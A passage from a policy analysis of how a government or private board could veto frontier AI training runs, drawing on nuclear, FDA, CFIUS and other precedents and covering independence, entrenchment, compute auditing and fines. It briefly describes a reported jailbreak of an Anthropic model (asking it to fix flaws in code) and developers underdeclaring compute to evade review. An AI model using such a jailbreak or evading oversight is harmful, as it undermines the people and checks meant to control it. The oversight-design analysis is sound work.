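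| Already spent | Still to spend | Expected harm needed to justify a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $2 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |

If the expected harm is $1.5 billion, the board should refuse the run at the start but let it continue at the halfway point, because nobody can recover the money already spent. Alder can predict this, so it has a reason to start quickly, spend heavily and leave the difficult safety work until the board is no longer willing to refuse. Anthropic's pledge to pause had a similar weakness, and Anthropic dropped it when pausing would have meant falling behind its rivals.

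An early decision point helps because the board can refuse before much money has been spent. For the same reason, later hold points should come just before the expensive stages of the run.

Written grounds make it harder for a board to give in. If the board has announced that no run may continue without tested monitors and then makes an exception for Alder, it must explain why publicly. Every other developer will read the explanation and may expect the same treatment. A board that cares about later cases therefore has a reason to refuse even when approval looks better in the current one.

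Under an ordinary veto, a training run continues if a nervous board does nothing. The statute could instead impose an automatic hold whenever a developer fails or skips a specified test, and keep the run stopped until the board issues a reasoned decision to restart it. This works only for failures that the law describes in advance, and a board under pressure could start to release every hold routinely.

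### Consent points in nuclear licensing

American nuclear regulators faced the same problem in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission let companies build reactors and decided later whether they could operate them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), trade unions challenged a construction permit for a reactor near Detroit because the Commission had not yet definitively found that the reactor would be safe to operate.

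The majority upheld the permit. The company was building at its own risk, and the Commission had no authority to consider its investment when deciding on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, each requiring a public hearing and the Commission's consent. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a white elephant.

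Later events give each side some support. The Commission licensed the reactor, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation. The accident does not show that the investment had influenced the decision to license it. In 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly completed Byron plant in Illinois, the first refusal of its kind. The owner appealed, supplied more evidence about the quality of construction and received a licence within a year. A regulator could therefore refuse a licence after a company had spent billions, but such refusals were very rare and this one did not last.

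Regulators had more influence earlier in a project, when they could demand changes to the design. In 1989 they introduced a combined licence, which moved the main decision to before construction by settling most safety questions then, when a refusal wastes the least money.

The most useful part of this precedent for AI is the gradual increase in reactor power, since a board could give a model tools and network access in similar steps. But an unlicensed reactor stays where it is and does little harm, whereas someone can steal a finished model that has no permission to operate. Reactors also take years to build, which gives inspectors far more time than a training run of a few months.

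### Clinical holds on drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block drug trials, a power that closely matches the legal form of a veto over AI training. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application and may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers, or too little information to judge the risk. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once a hold is in place, the company can no longer proceed just because the FDA hasn't responded, and must wait until the FDA lifts the hold.

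The FDA uses this power regularly. Two of its officials, Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, reported in 2016 that it had put on hold about 9% of the new applications it received in fiscal year 2013. That figure leaves out many of the problems its reviewers found, because they must try to resolve a problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless volunteers are in immediate and serious danger. Companies can resolve problems during the 30 days by changing the dose, the monitoring or the choice of volunteers.

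The FDA's veto is the best evidence that a veto with a short deadline can work for many years. The FDA handles more than a thousand applications a year under this veto, so its staff get constant practice and companies learn what it will accept. A board that reviewed 20 large training runs a year would get much less practice, and companies would have far fewer decisions to learn from.

The FDA can also back a hold with a stronger threat, which is to refuse to approve the drug. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, attributes the agency's power to its control over whether a company can market a drug. A company that ignored a hold would endanger the approval it needs to earn money from the drug. AI developers need no equivalent approval, and they can profit from using a model internally without selling it. The board would therefore need separate penalties for developers that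 ignore its refusal.

### Reviews of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It has 45 days for a first review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation. It can negotiate conditions with the buyer, but only the president can block a deal. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counts 2,263 full filings, called notices, over ten years. Nine of them (0.4%) led to a presidential decision, and companies withdrew 536 (about 24%) after an investigation had begun.

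| Year | Notices | Withdrawn after an investigation began | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 272 | 72 | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 87 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 57 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 58 | 2 |

The president blocked no deals from 2021 to 2023, but company withdrawals suggest that the power still had force. In 2025 the president blocked two deals, while companies withdrew 61 notices, usually after the committee had told them that the deal posed a security risk. They filed again in 51 cases and abandoned the deal in ten, three of them for commercial reasons. In the other seven, the committee could not find conditions that would remove the risk, or the companies rejected its terms. The committee also cleared 15 deals after the companies signed agreements to reduce the risk, for example by separating computer networks or restricting access to technology.

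Not all of the withdrawals are concessions. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the share of notices that companies withdrew and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025. Companies often refile to get more time to consider the committee's terms, but a slow or overstretched committee could also cause the increase. The share of notices that led to conditions fell from 18% to 12% over the same period, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*. The law firm Pillsbury attributes the decline partly to gaps in government funding and notes that it fits the administration's policy of speeding up investment. If Pillsbury is right, companies making safer deals can't explain the whole decline.

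The committee also looks for deals that nobody has filed. In 2025 it investigated 90 of them, opened 62 official inquiries and formally requested nine filings. These searches matter because most filing is voluntary. Companies also have a reason to file, because the committee can review an unfiled deal at any time but normally cannot reopen one it has cleared unless the companies misled it or broke their agreement.

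Two cases show how much harder a late decision is. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American video equipment maker, in February 2020 without filing with the committee. The committee contacted the companies four years later, when Jupiter's products were already in military systems, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Sues To Enforce President Trump's Order* (2026). President Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025. Mondaq's *Unsheathing Its Sword* reports that Suirui received at least two extensions and still did not sell, so the government sued in February 2026, the first lawsuit of its kind. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation To Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip And Wafer* (2026) describes a case involving far less money, in which the president ordered a buyer to undo a $2.92 million purchase of chip-making assets that it had completed in 2024 without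 filing.

A board for AI could copy both the searches and the protection for companies that file. The protection would have to be narrower, because a training run can produce alarming new evidence after the board has cleared it. The board would also have two disadvantages by comparison. Nobody can recall a stolen model, whereas a forced sale can return a business to American ownership. And leading American developers have many political allies in Washington, while foreign buyers usually have few.

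### Pathogen research and the cases that never arrived

In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services set up a special review for research that could make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Agencies that fund such work were to refer proposals to an expert group before paying for them. By 2021 the group had examined only three projects.

Scientists may have avoided such experiments because they expected a difficult review, which would count as deterrence. But the funding agencies decided which projects met the definition, so an agency that read it narrowly could keep a project from reaching the group. The National Institutes of Health decided that a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not qualify, and some scientists still dispute that decision. The experts received so few referrals that they had little chance to show whether they would refuse anything.

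A compute threshold leaves less room for this problem, because a developer can count operations more objectively than a funding agency can predict how a virus will change. But the problem would return if developers could decide whether a long series of reinforcement learning runs counted as one project. The pathogen review also depended on public money, which the government can withhold, whereas large AI developers mostly raise their own money.

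### Royal assent and the revival of an old power

A British bill becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. Queen Anne was the last to refuse, rejecting a Scottish militia bill in 1708 on her ministers' advice. The monarch still has the formal power, but Parliament does not soften its bills for fear of a refusal, because everyone involved knows that after three centuries without one, a monarch who refused against the government's advice would cause a constitutional crisis.

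A veto earlier in the legislative process has kept some of its force. Parliament needs the monarch's consent before it can fully debate certain bills that affect the Crown's powers or property. In 1999 ministers effectively used this power themselves by advising the Queen to withhold her consent from a bill that would have required Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq. She withheld it, and the bill went no further.

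The American veto developed in the opposite direction. Cameron and McCarty mention the view that early presidents vetoed bills only to protect the Constitution, and McCarty (2002) notes that historians and political scientists think the veto took on its modern role relatively late. *Veto Bargaining*, by Cameron, analyses how later presidents used vetoes and veto threats to win concessions from a hostile Congress. A neglected power can therefore recover if its holder has political support and a reason to use it.

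An AI board would have neither a president's electoral mandate nor a monarch's democratic reason to avoid using a veto. Its statute and technical staff should make its first refusal easier to defend, but each year without a refusal could still make the next one look more extraordinary. Short holds would help, because the board could use them for ordinary faults and keep developers used to stopping.

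### How to tell deterrence from disuse

A record without refusals is weak evidence either way about whether a veto still has force. Suppose a working board would refuse 2% of filings once developers understood its standard. With 20 filings a year, it would have about a 67% chance of refusing none in one year (0.98²⁰) and about a 13% chance of refusing none in five. An auditor therefore has to look at the files and the staff.

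| What to check | Sign of deterrence | Sign of disuse or routine approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | They meet the standard on arrival, or improve after questions | They fall short and the board clears them anyway |
| Withdrawn applications | The developer returns with better safeguards | The developer returns with the same plan and a new deadline |
| Cases never referred | The board searches for unfiled runs and finds few | Nobody searches, or a narrow definition excludes them |
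| Inspectors' objections | The board rarely overrules them, and explains why when it does | The board often overrules them, or keeps no record |
| Staff | They can review a file and order a hold before the deadline | Posts are empty and nobody has practised |

The inspectors' objections may be the most revealing of these. Cameron and McCarty suggest a similar test for the presidency. If presidents once hesitated to use the veto, more laws they opposed should have passed in that period. The equivalent for an AI board is the number of runs it allowed against its own inspectors' advice. A board that refuses nothing may simply be receiving good plans if it never overrules an inspector, but if it overrules them every month, its veto has probably lost its force.

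Amended plans are easier to fake, because Alder could leave an obvious safeguard out of its first draft and add it when the board asks, so that both sides appear to have achieved something. Comparing runs just above and just below the compute threshold would be a better test. If developers protect the larger runs much more carefully, the veto is probably changing their behaviour. If many runs stop just short of the threshold, that would also show that developers take the review seriously, although they would be avoiding it.

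A board that sees few difficult cases loses practice, which makes its readiness harder to judge from its files. Twice a year, it could test its staff with a realistic training plan that contains a hidden fault. They would have to find the fault, write the grounds for a veto and contact the data centre before the deadline. An outside auditor could publish the results without revealing any company's secrets.

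The law also has to deal with periods when the staff cannot work at all. Three gaps in government funding between October 2025 and April 2026 paused CFIUS's legal deadlines for more than 120 days in total. Alder's 45-day deadline would need to pause in the same way, or a long government shutdown would clear every run waiting for review.

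## Whether the body can stay independent and survive political pressure

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department had no published standard or fixed procedure for stopping an AI model. Officials could misuse a veto over training runs in the same way, to punish one company or favour another. The body holding the veto could also come to serve the companies it regulates, or a later government could abolish it.

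### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

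Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two export-control provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an export might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China. But it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and three of its advisory opinions had concluded that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

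The order was a form of prior approval for finished models, but the same legal theory might also apply to training. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems. A developer with many foreign researchers might then need the department's consent to continue a training run.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

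Officials blamed Anthropic. David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak when the government told him about it, and denied any link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody from the White House had raised this with the company.

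The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, officials say they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5, while a source close to Anthropic says it had 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true if a 90-minute deadline followed a day of argument.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, writing "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments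 or circumstances changed. None of the commitments identifies a specific fault in Fable 5, so the case does not show other developers what would satisfy the department.

The government's strongest argument is that it needed to act quickly. If a Chinese group was using the model, a 45-day review would have been far too slow, and officials may have had good reasons to keep their evidence secret. But the secrecy makes it impossible to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. A statute could allow fast action and limit the secrecy by making an emergency order expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private.

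### What each safeguard protects against

Lawmakers have several ways to protect a board from the companies it regulates and from politicians. Each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Threat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by several parties | One president or industry fills the board with allies | Disagreements can leave seats empty |
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new president replaces everyone at once | Poor or outdated members stay for years |
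| Protection from dismissal | A president dismisses members who refuse a favoured company's run | Voters have nobody to hold responsible for a bad decision |
| Funding outside yearly budgets | Politicians starve the board of money | Elected officials lose some control, and whoever pays may gain it |
| Limits on moving to and from industry | Members favour a past or future employer | Fewer experts are willing to serve |
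| Published reasons | Officials hide favouritism or a private bargain | Writing takes time and may expose secrets |
| Court review | The board acts arbitrarily or exceeds its powers | Cases cause delay, and judges may lack technical knowledge |

The last two would have helped Anthropic most in June, because it would have known what to fix and had a clear way to challenge the order.

Having several parties appoint the members is harder in a federal agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that leaders of Congress cannot appoint the members of a body that enforces federal law. They can recommend candidates, and a statute can limit how many seats one political party holds. But a president who can dismiss members can defeat the purpose of that limit by removing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty.

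Congress can also cut funding that comes from outside the yearly budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In 2025, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half with an ordinary law. A board funded by developer fees could keep working through a government shutdown, but Congress could still lower the fees.

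Strict limits on moving between the board and industry could leave the board without enough experts. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Few engineers would accept a government salary if they could not return to industry for five years. A narrower rule would keep inspectors away from their former employer's files and bar them from joining a company for a year after judging one of its runs.

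Courts can review a veto before it takes effect, as well as correct mistakes afterwards. Under a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

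Federal judges serve for life, so this plan would protect a company well against a hostile official. It would not help if an official was unwilling to act, because the judge could stop a dangerous model only if the department asked. The plan's grounds for stopping a model, like the FRONTIER Act's requirement of an "imminent" risk, also suit finished models better than planned training runs.

### What a federal board can still have after Trump v. Slaughter

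In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court removed the traditional protection of independent regulators against dismissal without cause. Since 1914, the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had served seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 because they did not fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

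On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against her. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The majority held that these are all executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. A federal board that could order a developer to stop a training run would almost certainly fall under the same rule. Its members could still have fixed terms, but a president could end them early.

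The Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve the same day, by five votes to four. It relied on the central bank's history and on the principle that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy. An AI board has no comparable history. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, wrote that the Federal Reserve ruling was "in serious tension" with Slaughter. Because the Court was so divided over the Federal Reserve, it is unlikely to create another exception soon.

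When the Court finds protection from dismissal unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. A law that ignored the ruling could therefore give the president control of a veto that Congress made strong because it expected an independent board to hold it. Congress could guard against this with a clause that cancels the veto, or narrows its grounds, if a court removes the protection.

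Congress can still restrict how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. If each party held some of the seats, a supermajority rule could force the president's allies to win over at least one opponent, but the agency might act more slowly or not at all.

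Under a veto system, a run goes ahead if the board fails to act. If the five-member Review Board needed four votes to refuse Alder's run, two members friendly to Alder could protect it. A supermajority rule therefore protects companies from a partisan veto but makes a dangerous run harder to stop. If the board needed three members for a quorum and the president dismissed three, every run would go ahead when its 45 days expired. Under prior approval, the same rules would let two members block any run, and an empty board would halt them all.

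A better arrangement might give the first decision to professional inspectors. If they objected, the run would be held for 30 days unless four board members voted to release it sooner. A president could not then release a favoured company's run by emptying the board. After 30 days, the government would have to persuade a judge to continue the hold, so leaving the board empty would not block a disfavoured company indefinitely either.

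The inspectors' protection from dismissal is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency head. The Court also distinguished powers to enforce the law from powers to investigate and inform. Congress might therefore be able to protect an office that inspects training runs and publishes its findings but has no power to stop a run. The president's appointee could still ignore that office's warning, but the public would know about it.

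Congress cannot solve the problem by keeping the veto for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel the attorney general's decision to allow an immigrant to stay. Congress had passed nearly 300 provisions for such "legislative vetoes" over 50 years. The Court held that Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and present it to the president. A Senate committee therefore could not stop Alder's run by voting against it. A statute could require the board to notify Congress and wait 30 days before clearing a run, but the president could veto any bill Congress then passed to stop the run.

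### A private board funded by industry

Because Slaughter concerns government officers, some proposals would give the main decisions to a private body. Thomas would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' regulator, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Thomas first proposed this in April 2026, three months before Hassabis proposed a body based on the same model. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was also considering the idea.

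Under Thomas's plan, only the private board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. (FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry.) Developers would elect the industry members together, so that no company had its own seat. A levy on companies that provide computing power would supply the money, with upper and lower limits set in the statute.

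The board would still depend on a government supervisor, whose leaders the president could dismiss. The supervisor would approve the board's rules and budget, hear appeals and be able to reject new members. It must have these powers because American courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. In 2024, an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private board's order to stop a training run might also have to wait for a chance at government review, at least if stopping the run would seriously damage the company.

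A president could therefore still let a favoured developer go ahead by having the supervisor overturn the board's refusal. He could also use the supervisor against a disfavoured developer, because Thomas would let it enforce the rules directly. Having a private board would make both harder to hide, because its staff would keep their jobs and their records. Thomas would also require the supervisor to give reasons for any rule it imposed, and it should have to do the same when it reverses a refusal.

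The larger danger is capture by industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* likens company funding to the credit-rating system that Lorica criticises. It also describes concern about "composition drift", in which public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a board may formally keep its public majority while its priorities move towards the industry's.

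Thomas expects rivalry to limit capture, because each developer wants its competitors inspected. Rivalry should help prevent a rule that favours one company, but not a weak rule that suits them all. His nomination process also gives industry considerable power, because a candidate would need majorities of both the industry members and the independent members. On a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry members could block any candidate they considered too strict.

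The levy is better than fees that developers pay directly, because no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. But some companies, such as Amazon, both sell computing power and develop their own models. The Council on Foreign Relations would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining "safe". That is a stronger protection, although a foundation or Congress would probably have to fund the standards.

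A private board would also need a legal right to enter data centres and read training records, because companies now decide what evaluators may see. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make the board a major target for foreign spies.

FINRA is a reasonable model for examining companies, and a body like it could pay for expertise that the civil service cannot afford. FINRA is a weaker model for making the final decision to refuse a run. Thomas's plan provides for auditing training and testing models before deployment, including models for internal use, but not for stopping a run in progress. Lawmakers would have to add that power, and a government official or a court would probably have to confirm each order.

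### State boards and international organisations

Slaughter concerns the powers of the US president, so it does not prevent a state from protecting its own officials from dismissal. If its constitution allowed it, California could create a board whose members the governor could dismiss only for misconduct. Such a board could be more independent of the president than any federal agency. But Congress could override the state law, and companies could move their runs elsewhere. A state board might also favour a company that paid a large share of the state's taxes.

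The staff of a treaty organisation would be independent of any one president, because several governments would appoint and pay them. But the organisation could come to depend on the members that provide most of its money or host the largest data centres. Member states might also protect their own companies or trade votes. The organisation's refusal to allow a training run would not bind an American company unless Congress gave it legal effect. Opponents would then argue that Congress had unlawfully handed executive power to foreigners.

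The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a better precedent for independent inspection than for an independent veto. The agency can report that a country has broken its commitments, but it cannot shut the country's plants, and the UN Security Council decides on any sanctions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) overstates the agency's authority by presenting its inspections as a form of veto.

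### A veto for researchers and affected communities

For military uses of AI research, Sahoo and colleagues would instead give a binding veto to researchers and the communities most exposed to the harm, such as people living under surveillance or where armies use automated weapons. The veto would cover transferring and deploying research, but not conducting or publishing it.

The veto would apply only in circumstances an institution had defined in advance, such as credible evidence of military use or a breach of international law. The group would decide collectively, the other side could appeal, and the rules would protect members from retaliation. This would not require a treaty or statute, because a university could write the veto into its contracts and a funder could make it a condition of a grant.

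The proposal addresses the risk that the government itself wants the dangerous use, a risk that a federal board handles badly. A president who can dismiss the board can also press it to clear a military project or obstruct a company that refuses one. People outside the government have less reason to comply and, unlike the industry members of a FINRA-style board, have no financial interest in the project.

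Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a simple model. As responsibility spreads along a chain of *n* organisations, the share that anyone can enforce is:

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

Here α is the chance that each additional organisation cooperates. With the default values of α = 0.95 and six organisations, ρ is about 13%. With a veto, the model sets ρ to 100%. This is an assumption, because the model leaves out the possibility that someone captures, ignores or abolishes the veto. The paper acknowledges the risk of capture by hostile actors.

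The approach is also hard to transfer to large training runs. Most take place inside companies, where a university or a public funder has little say. A dangerous run could affect almost anyone, so it is unclear which communities should choose the representatives. The representatives would also need technical staff to judge a security plan. A more practical version would reserve some of a board's seats for people from outside government and industry, and let them publish dissents.

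### Making the power hard to remove

The rules that make a veto over training runs hard to create can also make it hard to repeal. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House from January 2027 and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to pass a law that Trump opposed. If they succeeded, a later Congress would need the same majorities to repeal the law over the veto of a president who supported it.

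| Method | How opponents could remove the power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal statute | Pass another statute | A president can leave the board empty without repealing anything |
| Supermajority rule | Win the larger majority | One Congress cannot impose the rule on the next |
| Charter of a private body | Amend the charter by its own rules | Congress can override it |
| Treaty | Renegotiate it or withdraw | American presidents have left treaties without the Senate's consent |
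| State law passed by voters | In California, usually hold another popular vote | Federal law can override it |

A supermajority rule is useful mainly inside an organisation, where it can prevent a simple majority from changing the veto's scope. In a treaty, it would stop the largest member from rewriting the rules alone, but that member could still leave. The consequences of leaving therefore matter more than the formal rule. A country that would lose access to chips or to a shared model has a good reason to stay, even under a government that dislikes the veto.

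Congress could also make accepting the veto a condition of a developer's permission to operate. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require every AI company to hold a public charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies. A charter could require a company to accept an outside veto over its training runs, and a company that refused would risk losing its right to operate.

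But this would make politics more important. After Chadha, Congress would probably have to approve each large company by passing a law, which the president could veto. A president could then threaten to block the charter of a company that had offended him. Companies would also have a strong reason to fund the campaigns of members who would vote on their charters.

None of these methods protects a power completely. Officials can weaken a veto without abolishing it, by appointing people who oppose it, narrowing its definitions or ignoring its inspectors. Entrenchment works best when somebody outside the board can object. For example, a statute could let state attorneys general ask a court to enforce the board's deadlines if the president left the board without members. The court would first have to accept that the states had a right to sue.

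### Mistakes, expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. If Congress made the compute threshold very hard to change, the board could not adjust it as training methods improved. If companies captured the board early, its long terms and secure funding would protect it from reform. Opponents of a veto can reasonably ask why a government that understands AI poorly in 2027 should bind later ones.

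One reply is to let the whole law expire unless Congress renews it. The United States tried this with the law that created independent counsels, prosecutors whom a court appointed to investigate senior officials. Congress passed it in 1978, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it end in 1999, after investigations had angered both parties. The expiry date made it easy to end an arrangement that many people considered a mistake, but it also gave the politicians whom the law constrained regular chances to end it by doing nothing.

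An AI law with an expiry date would have the same weakness. Companies would only need to delay the renewal, which is much easier than getting a repeal passed, and the board might avoid refusing a powerful company's run in the year before the vote. If the law instead required a scheduled review but had no expiry date, the board would keep its power even if Congress did nothing. But reviewers may then find a serious fault that nobody corrects.

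Congress could reduce both problems by letting the power to stop a run continue until repeal, while making the compute threshold and security standards expire every two years. The board would have to publish evidence for each new version. If it missed the deadline, the old version would stay in force for no more than six months. Jayapal's charters would need reapproval every ten years, which is far too slow for these details, because at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimate, the largest runs would become 64 times as large in three years.

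An outside reviewer should examine the board periodically, perhaps every five years. The reviewer would need to read the files on runs the board cleared as well as those it refused, because a captured board would do most of its damage by clearing runs it should refuse. The reviewer would also need funding from a different source than the board's. Congress could commit to voting on the reviewer's recommendations within 90 days, although either chamber could later change its rules to avoid the vote.

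## Whether a refusal can be enforced at home and abroad

If Alder starts its run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after the Review Board has refused it, the Board must notice the run, find the machines and get somebody to switch them off. The penalty must also leave Alder worse off than if it had obeyed. A government can do all of this on its own territory, because large runs need expensive chips that few companies own. Developers in other countries are much harder to reach, and no treaty yet limits what they may train.

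### Finding and stopping a run inside one country

If Alder rents its chips, the Board can check Alder's figures against those of the data centre's owner. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular, anonymised reports on how much the chips are working. Suppose Alder declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the operator reports that 100,000 chips were busy for 90 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, a realistic working speed for an Nvidia H100, they would have performed:

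100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 30 times what Alder declared. Alder may have an innocent explanation, such as using most of the chips to serve customers, so the report gives the Board a reason to ask questions but does not prove a violation.

Inspectors can then visit the site. Belfield suggests that they check chips or racks at random, which costs less than checking everything and exposes fewer trade secrets. If somebody had tampered with 5% of the racks, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered rack (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They could also interview staff, who may know about projects the company has not reported.

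The Board could stop the run by ordering a cloud provider to suspend Alder's account. This is quick, and the provider has little reason to resist if it faces a fine itself. If Alder owns the data centre, the Board has to order Alder to switch off its own machines, and may need officers with a court order to enforce this. The order should also cover the partly trained model, because Alder could otherwise resume from a saved checkpoint somewhere else.

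The government could also cut off Alder's supply of new chips. Belfield proposes letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips needed for frontier training. Because chips become outdated quickly, this is a serious threat to a company that expects to compete for years, but it would not stop a training run on chips the company already has.

Fast enforcement matters because a training run could finish before the government files a lawsuit. The government took about seven months to sue Suirui for not selling Jupiter Systems, and Alder's run would take about three months.

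### What size of penalty would deter

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, so a 100-day violation would cost at least $100 million. Leading American developers rarely publish what their runs cost, so any comparison relies on estimates. Renting 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each costs about $432 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. The minimum fine would add 23% to that cost. Belfield expected in 2024 that frontier runs would soon cost billions of dollars, and the fine would add only 5% to the cost of a $2 billion run. The fine is also less than one day of Anthropic's reported fixed computing commitments, which average about $800 million a week.

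The cost of the run is not the best yardstick, however. A fine deters if the developer expects to lose more from it than it gains from the run:

chance of punishment × total fine > gain from disobeying

If Alder expects a $1 billion profit after paying for the run, the fine needed to deter it depends heavily on how likely the Board is to catch it.

| Chance of punishment | Total fine needed | Daily fine over 100 days |
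|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $11 million |
| 50% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 20% | $5 billion | $50 million |

Alder could also halve a daily fine by using twice as many chips and finishing in half the time. The fine should therefore continue until Alder gives up the model, not just until training ends. A fine based on revenue also grows with the company. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, enough to deter Alder if the chance of punishment were above 67%.

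No fine is certain to deter a company that believes the model will make it dominant, or one that will go bankrupt without it. Taking the model away is a better penalty in those cases because it removes the reason for disobeying. The Sanders–Casar bill includes both this penalty and prison sentences for individuals. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so even a small risk of prison may deter more than a large corporate fine.

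Criminal penalties should apply only to people who knowingly continue a refused run, not to engineers who make a mistake. If staff feared prison for an honest error, they would be more likely to hide it. Prosecutions also take far longer than training runs, so they can deter a violation but not interrupt one. A workable law would therefore suspend the computing first, then impose revenue-based fines and forfeiture on the company.

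### The agreement drafted by MIRI's governance team

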